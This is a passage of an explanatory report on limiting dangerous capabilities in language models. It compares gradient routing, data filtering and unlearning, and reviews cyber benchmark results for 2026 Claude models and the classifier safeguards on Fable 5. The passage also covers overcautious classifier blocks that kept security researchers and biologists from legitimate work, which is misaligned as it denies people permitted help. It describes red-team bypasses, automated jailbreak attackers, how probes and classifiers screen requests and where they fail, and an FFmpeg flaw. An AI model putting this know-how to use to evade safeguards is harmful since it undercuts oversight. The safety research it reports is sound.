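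Filtering took five training runs to produce the experiment's five versions of the model, and GRAM took one. A developer can switch each of GRAM's four modules on or off, so one run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues tested six: each module alone, no modules and all four together. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. FT-LoRA got worse in every category when Roland and colleagues attached all its adapters at once, which would matter to a customer who needs more than one subject.

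GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, treated the unlabelled text as general text for filtering and FT-LoRA, and let all of GRAM's modules learn from it. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99. Like Shilov and colleagues' finding with Spanish, this suggests that the part of a network marked for a subject absorbs what the model learns from related text, even when that text is unlabelled.

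Both teams hid labels at random in these tests. Real classifiers make non-random errors, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence on this point because its labelling errors were natural, though its subject was ordinary biology.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of text in proportion. GRAM and FT-LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, while general performance held steady. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language from specialised text, while larger ones learn more of the specialised content, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere.

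The scaling results cover a single configuration, which kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so they don't show how the effect of removing virology changes with model size. At 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, each method had only one training run. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their training procedure at that size.

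Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the simulated attacker had the same small amount of text at every model size. This was a smaller fraction of the larger models' training text, so some of the improvement was to be expected. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more text or computing power might recover much more of the knowledge.

A compute ratio also doesn't measure absolute ability. Roland and colleagues note that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones, even though the larger models had fallen further behind ordinary models of the same size. An attacker cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with a version the developer never released, so a wider gap doesn't by itself mean that a larger model is safer.

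*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which were the largest models it had been used on so far, according to the paper. The researchers froze a pretrained model and attached removable adapters to catch unwanted behaviour learned in later training. This suggests that gradient routing can run on larger models, but the frozen model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining, including any hazardous knowledge.

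### The methods side by side

The table compares how the methods performed in the experiments described so far. Nobody has tested all of them under the same conditions, and Roland and colleagues used MaxEnt rather than RMU as their example of unlearning.

| Method | Selectivity | Robustness to retraining | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Partial; harmless uses of the same concept suffer | Low | Brief extra training of a finished model | 32 billion parameters |
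| Data filtering | Good for broad subjects, unproven for narrow ones | High | A full training run for each version | 6.9 billion |
| SGTM | Better than filtering when labels are imperfect | About the same as strict filtering | About 5–6% more compute for the same general ability | 254 million |
| GRAM | Close to filtering; better when labels are missing | About the same as filtering | One training run for all versions, with slightly more neurons in use | 5 billion |
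| FT-LoRA | Close to filtering; worse with several adapters attached | About the same as filtering | One shared training run plus an adapter for each subject | 5 billion |

Unlearning is the only one of these methods that can be applied to an existing model, and it is the least robust. A developer planning a new open-weight model has better options, such as training it with GRAM, deleting the hazardous modules before release and keeping the full version for itself. Current evidence suggests that retraining the public version to recover the hazardous knowledge would be about as hard as retraining a model built on filtered data. With a closed model, a developer could use GRAM to switch a module on only for vetted customers.

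The evidence that GRAM outperforms FT-LoRA is weaker than the evidence that either outperforms unlearning. GRAM and FT-LoRA performed about equally when every label was correct and only one add-on was in use. FT-LoRA is also simpler, because a developer can add adapters to an ordinary filtered model without changing how pretraining works. But Roland and colleagues warn that small adapters may not have room for a subject with far more training text than their experiments used.

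### What deletion may not reach

All the SGTM and GRAM results measure how well a model predicts the next token. Prediction is a good general guide to ability, but a model could become much worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the few questions that matter to an attacker. It could also lose the ability to answer those questions while predicting the papers almost as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked that their SGTM model's errors were spread across many biology words rather than concentrated in a few extreme cases, which makes a superficial effect less likely. Their models were too small to produce meaningful scores on WMDP, so the researchers couldn't test for hazardous knowledge directly.

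None of the GRAM models went through the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation. For example, the general weights might learn from answers the model wrote with its virology module switched on. Production use would also add complexity that developers may not want. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

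A model without its virology module could still read about virology in a prompt, just as a filtered model can. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing Roland and colleagues' work asked whether GRAM would stay useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could still monitor what users enter, and that forcing an attacker to supply large amounts of virology text at least makes misuse harder. The added difficulty is small, though, if the model needs only one or two papers.

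Entanglement is a more basic limit. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from desirable ones that overlap heavily with it. Their experiments don't test such heavy overlap, because each of the four subjects has its own literature or programming language, which made the text easy to label. Confining only the dangerous part of virology would raise the same labelling problem as filtering a narrow category of weapons text, although absorption may make labelling mistakes less harmful.

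Much of the text that could teach a model cybersecurity skills can lie outside the text labelled as cybersecurity. The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. But the general training text still included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary computer code, about 60 times as much as the cybersecurity text. A much more capable model could learn from that code how programs work and where they fail, and it would keep those skills after the module was deleted.

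## Frontier models whose makers held back cyber training

Anthropic's 2026 models give some idea of how much hacking skill a model can gain from ordinary code. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train several of them for cybersecurity, and it tested them on the same benchmarks as its strongest models. Nobody designed this comparison as an experiment, but it may still show the effect of the difference in training. It works only if the models are otherwise alike, and they may not be.

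### The emergence claim for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. The paper attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says that the same improvements help the model both patch and exploit flaws.

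Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 web browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran both models on open-source programs, starting once from each of about 7,000 entry points, and graded the damage on five levels. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

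Anthropic's statement that the model was "not explicitly trained" rules out only training aimed at hacking, and outsiders can't verify it. The training data still included public web pages, many of which explain how attacks work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lends the emergence claim some support, because general ability rose unusually fast at the same time as hacking ability. On Anthropic's internal index of general capability, progress in the period up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. The company attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers and withholds the details. The emergence claim predicts that general ability and hacking would rise together, but we would also see this if one of the undisclosed advances happened to help with hacking in particular.

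Independent tests confirm the skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

The institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but later told Anthropic that it had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

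These networks have no active defenders, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The tests measured the model's abilities, so they can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation of how the model acquired them.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Every entry in the table starts as 65,535, which means that the part doesn't belong to a slice yet. A normal frame has only a handful of slices. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty entry as part of that slice.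 It then writes data outside the memory set aside for the picture and crashes.

An attacker could use this flaw to write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. To take over a program, an attacker usually has to control what the program writes and where, use that to change which instructions it runs next, and get past modern software's defences at each stage. Mythos Preview can fail at this too. It found a memory flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from one another but couldn't produce a working exploit for it.

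The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for selectivity because defenders must find flaws to repair them, but often don't need a complete exploit. A model that was good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them would keep much of the benefit and remove some of the danger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to build the separate parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

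Cheng and colleagues used ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides exploitation into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage from a flaw. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, and it ran code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws. On the same test software, no other model did this for any of them. Cheng and colleagues ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

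Claude models therefore became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. A later model that finds flaws well but is weaker at exploiting them may be at an earlier stage of the same development.

### Attempts to limit cyber skill in Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" its cyber skills, or lower them more than its other abilities, but a good deal of skill remained. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency) that real attackers had recently exploited. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit, one of the 12.

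Anthropic later wrote a set of offensive tasks, including developing ransomware and worms, to test its safeguards. It designed the tasks so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. In its results for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that on its internal benchmark, an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks even with the default safeguards on. We can't tell from this evidence how good Opus 4.7 would have been without the attempted reduction, so the reduction could have had anywhere from no effect to a substantial one.

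Anthropic says it intentionally did not train Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The model still outperformed Opus 4.6 on such tasks. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a rough description. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78.1% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 also produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded.

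Anthropic likewise says it did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, on cybersecurity tasks. Sonnet 5 never produced a complete exploit on ExploitBench or in the Firefox test. It did slightly better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at reaching intermediate steps on both, but on CyberGym it reproduced 52.7% of the flaws, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

With so many tasks, a fall of 12.5 points is much too large to be chance. It is the closest these results come to showing a cyber skill decline while related skills improved, which might happen if Sonnet 4.6 had received some relevant training that Sonnet 5 lacked. But on OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic benchmark that also involves finding flaws, Sonnet 5 found at least a crash in 54.5% of the target programs, compared with 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall on CyberGym, and the cause could be as simple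 as Sonnet 5 giving up sooner.

### Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5

A closer comparison is between Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its cyber skills to general improvements. Anthropic says Opus 5 performs comparably to Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and better on some.

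Four tests allow a direct comparison. OSS-Fuzz has about 830 entry points into open-source software. The model has to find a flaw without hints and exploit it as far as possible, from a crash to full control. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes and has to produce a working exploit, with 250 attempts in all. ExploitBench gives credit for each of its 16 steps. CyScenarioBench, from Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack with many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

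The table also includes Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which came out in September. Anthropic ran all of these tests with its safeguards off, so blocked requests don't explain the differences. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: a crash or worse | 61.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
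| OSS-Fuzz: full control (targets) | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench: average steps, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 | 12.61 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | – | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% | – |

Anthropic's Opus 5 card wrongly says that Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets. According to the Sonnet 5 card, that was the share on which it failed, and the Mythos 5 card gives its success rate as 61.5%. Opus 5 therefore improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 percentage points, rather than 41.

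Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score within a point of each other at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5.1 scores no higher than either, although it is well ahead on every measure of exploitation in the table, so the test may have a ceiling near 80%. The models have to find flaws in fully patched software, and some targets may contain no more flaws these models could find. If so, the test can't show which model is best at finding flaws.

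The difference in full control on OSS-Fuzz, 4 targets against 13, isn't decisive on its own. If the two models were equally likely to gain full control, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the other tests show a difference in the same direction, so it probably isn't just chance.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is widest on Firefox. The test supplies the crashes, so the models don't have to find the flaws, though Anthropic reads the result as more evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts, compared with 90.0% for Mythos 5. Partial progress here means gaining control of a register, a small store of data inside the processor, which is already a step towards an exploit. Opus 5 completed the exploit in 60% of the attempts that reached this stage and Mythos 5 in 98%,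 so the two models differ mainly in the later stages of exploitation.

The design of the Firefox test may exaggerate that difference. A model has to pick a crash it can exploit from those supplied, so learning to exploit a single promising flaw could improve its results in many of the 250 attempts. A working exploit also requires every stage to succeed, so a modest difference in reliability at each stage can look like a missing skill. If there were ten equally hard stages, a model that got each one right 94% of the time would complete 54% of its exploits, while a model that got each one right 99% of the time would complete 90%.

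The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is narrower on ExploitBench because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps. Opus 5 completed about 6% fewer steps on average than Mythos 5, but it produced a complete exploit in 24% of runs, compared with 32% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic says Opus 5 approached Mythos 5's performance on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index, when each model had two hours per flaw. The tested model also judges whether it exploited the intended flaw or a different one, so its errors of judgement could affect its score.

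### Independent results on simulated networks

AISI's tests of Opus 5 are the main independent check, and they found little difference between it and Mythos 5. Anthropic quotes AISI as reporting that an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. An early version of Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another range, Doing Life, adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security.

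AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Getting through such a network depends on persistence and planning, and probably less on writing difficult browser exploits like those the Firefox test requires. This would explain why Opus 5 keeps up on the ranges but falls behind on Firefox.

CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well. It also tests long operations, yet Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its challenges and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Its networks have defences that respond to the attacker and AISI's ranges don't, which may explain the different result. The benchmark also has only nine challenges, too few to support a firm conclusion.

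The difference between these models may matter little to an organisation with a poorly secured network, because an attacker who is already inside could do about as much damage with Opus 5 as with Mythos 5 if both were available without safeguards. Opus 5's weakness would matter more to the makers of browsers and operating systems, because attackers need sophisticated exploits to get past those products' built-in defences.

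### Whether omitted training explains the gap

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* presents the exploit gap as the intended result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Anthropic itself makes a weaker claim, that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. This leaves open how much security work appeared in the model's ordinary programming tasks, and the company doesn't say that the omission caused the gap.

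On Firefox, Opus 5 is 36 points behind Mythos 5 and about 18 points behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train Opus 5 or Mythos Preview to hack. If these statements are accurate, something other than deliberate cyber training has to account for the gap between those two models, which is about half of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

Cyber training could explain the second half only if Mythos 5 had some. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5's cyber results without saying whether it trained the model on cyber tasks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's launch, the company has not disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

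At least two explanations fit both the emergence claim and the gap. Exploitation skill may emerge at a level of general ability that the Mythos models have passed and Opus 5 is only now reaching. In that case, leaving out cyber training may have made very little difference. Alternatively, general ability may be enough to make a model good at hacking, and specialised training may make it better. Anthropic could then make its models somewhat weaker at exploitation by leaving out that training, but it couldn't keep the skill out altogether.

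There is some reason to think size is involved. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the price gap between Fable and the Opus line to Fable being a larger model. Price is weak evidence of size, since companies also charge more for better products.

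Opus 5's strength in other areas is the best argument that the gap is specific to hacking. Anthropic judges it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, and their general scores are often close. If a single general ability determined performance on every task, a model that matched Mythos 5 elsewhere should have matched it on Firefox too. But models that are "comparable on many evaluations" can still differ slightly in general ability, and because a multi-stage exploit requires success at every stage, a small lead for Mythos 5 could produce a large gap.

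The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is a further reason for doubt. The two models find flaws equally well on OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5 produces fewer complete exploits. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 in much the same way. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held back Mythos 5's cyber training, so this pattern is not a sign that a developer has held back training.

In a better experiment, similar to the filtering experiments, a developer would give two copies of one pretrained model the same further training, except that only one would practise cyber tasks. Outside testers would then compare the copies on both ordinary programming and exploitation. None of the comparisons between these models has that design, and only a developer could run such an experiment.

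### How quickly the skill arrived anyway

Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 for cybersecurity. Yet the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, and the success rate on Firefox rose from 8.8% to 52.4%. Leaving out the training may have had some effect, but it didn't prevent a large increase in exploitation ability from one model to the next.

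In July, Opus 5 also averaged slightly more steps on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview had, although it remained well behind on Firefox. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only three and a half months earlier. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as not optimised for cybersecurity, reached that level on ExploitBench in two months. Anthropic released Opus 5 with cyber classifiers, which suggests that it wasn't relying on holding back cyber training to keep the model safe.

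Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative about what cyber training adds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 steps on ExploitBench in the results Anthropic published with Mythos 5, less than half of Opus 5's average. A model without deliberate cyber training, such as Opus 5, can therefore be far better at writing exploits than another company's recent frontier model. But the effect of cyber training can't be determined from this comparison without details of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

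### Biology

Anthropic prefers classifiers to data filtering in biology. It released Fable 5 with classifiers that limit access to the model's abilities in frontier biology research, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to the same abilities in Mythos 5. Anthropic also presents the life sciences as a strength of its models. It says Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's internal and partner life-science benchmarks, which include protein design and organic chemistry.

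Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some of them. If Opus 5 were simply a smaller model that lagged in every specialised field, we would expect it to lag on these tests too. The results are therefore some evidence that its weakness in exploitation is specific to hacking.

However, Anthropic doesn't fully trust the automated biology results. It says it has other evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in biology, and it relied on that evidence in concluding that Opus 5 falls short of its higher weapons threshold. The automated tests may therefore be missing a real difference in biological skill. If so, Opus 5 may trail Mythos 5 in both biology and cybersecurity for the same general reason.

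## Classifiers and restricted access in deployed models

Anthropic relies on classifiers to limit misuse of Opus 5, and relies on them even more for its strongest models. The dangerous capability stays in the model, and Anthropic tries to separate harmful uses from ordinary ones by controlling which requests the model answers and who can make them.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but classifiers stop it from answering requests in several risky areas. Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks, and at launch only a small group of vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions trigger no classifier, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

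The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in cyber evaluations that didn't try to evade them. The same weights without classifiers built working exploits in 88.4% of attempts on Firefox. None of the removal experiments produced so large a difference in a dangerous skill with so little effect on unrelated ones. But anyone who gets past the classifiers or steals the weights can still use the skill. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities.

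### How Fable 5 screens a request

Fable 5's cyber safeguards have two stages. First, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number in a layer's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the conversation resembles the dangerous examples in the probe's training data. The probe needs little computing power because the model has already produced the activations. It passes any suspicious conversation to a separate language model, and the system then uses both outputs to decide whether to block the conversation.

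Suppose the probe flags 99.5% of attacks and 10% of harmless conversations, and the second classifier blocks the same shares of the attacks and harmless conversations it receives from the probe. Together they block about 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations, and the second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only about a tenth of the traffic. The second classifier never receives the attacks the probe misses, so the probe has to flag too much rather than too little.

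Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on variations that imitate attempts to evade the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

When the classifiers block a request in one of Claude's apps, the most recent Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Companies that use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal by default, but can choose to have a fallback model answer.

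This fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because a student whose question triggers a classifier still gets an answer from a capable model. It also means that a blocked user loses only the abilities that the fallback model lacks. In cybersecurity that difference was large, since Opus 4.8 rarely completed an exploit.

In biology it may be much smaller. By August, Anthropic had made Opus 5 the fallback for biology requests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had performed similarly on automated weapons-related tests, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger. Much of the protection against weapons requests probably comes from an older, narrower set of classifiers that Anthropic applies to all its recent frontier models.

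### Where Anthropic drew the line

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers blocked exploitation, other offensive work and tasks that could serve either attack or defence, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had them block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through but also blocks more ordinary ones.

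The biology block was broader still, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. One reason was a test of whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of modified viral shells, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The test used unpublished data, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train its models for the task, yet Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

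The classifier for AI development is much narrower. It targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chips, and Anthropic says it shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. The company says it is concerned that other developers could build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. The classifier distinguishes the few organisations that could train a frontier model from everyone else. It doesn't separate dangerous research skills from ordinary engineering, and Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

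### How the line moved

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration had cited security concerns.

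The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the bypass reached the safety margin but not the skills that weaker models lack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

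Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the problem minor, but the fix also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Opus 5, released later that month, is less restricted. It is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies distribute. Anthropic says attackers make more use of searches in binaries. Someone defending their own program normally has its source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. But the type of file is an imperfect guide to intent, because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and defenders sometimes have to examine a binary when a supplier won't share the code.

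SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They still blocked exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation than Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, so a wrongly allowed request does less damage.

In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. The company also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use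 research, but that wording is much less precise than the figure for fallbacks.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The classifier had become good at distinguishing patients from virologists, but it is much harder to distinguish virologists by their purpose. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that work would resemble one for help with a poison.

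### What the blocks cost

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, and the blocks fall mostly on a few professions. If everyone used the model equally often, and 4% of users were security specialists and biologists who triggered a classifier in every session while nobody else ever did, the average would be only 4%, even though those specialists were paying for a model that never helped them with their work.

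Complaints from security researchers in June suggest that some were close to that position. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These individual reports don't establish how common the problem was, but Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

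Ordinary refusal rates can miss this drawback. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the API without special instructions. But the test covers the company's whole usage policy rather than focusing on professional security or biology work, and a request that Opus 4.8 answers presumably doesn't count as refused.

### Why most alarms are false

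Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles one million sessions, of which ten are malicious. Its classifier detects 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will catch about ten malicious sessions and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged session is malicious is

P = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

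where p is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. With these figures, P is about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

Catching more of the malicious sessions hardly helps, because even catching all ten would leave 10,000 false alarms. For half of the flagged sessions to be malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

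The detection rate in this example is realistic for attackers who don't disguise what they are doing. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). This took 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work before it was flagged. The false-positive rate in the example may be too low. If classifiers triggered in 5% of a million sessions, they would flag 50,000, of which at most ten could be malicious. Anthropic intends some of those blocks, because it wants to withhold dual-use work from unvetted users whatever their purpose.

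A second check can remove many false alarms. If it also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, about ten true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because both may flag a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus.

How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Sending 10,000 harmless sessions to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but banning 10,000 innocent customers would be unacceptable. Having staff read each of those sessions for five minutes would take more than 800 hours. A company needs further evidence, such as repeated alarms from one account, before taking serious action. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify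 false alarms.

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The detected attempts would make the account conspicuous, so attackers have reason to use many accounts.

### How well the safeguards hold

Attackers and testers have bypassed safeguards of this kind, including some of Fable 5's. The worst case would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks. As of the end of June, Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

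The UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about attacks within a few hours of getting access to the final safeguards. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

The automated attacker that Anthropic had used on Opus 4.7 could converse with a model for up to 400 turns on each short offensive task, going back or starting again when blocked. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its own default safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two bypasses, which each worked on only one task. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface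 or rewind a conversation after a block, so a determined attacker would have better tools than they did.

Anthropic expects the cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and would then rely on noticing the bypass and updating the safeguards. This approach is useful only while the model runs on servers the company controls.

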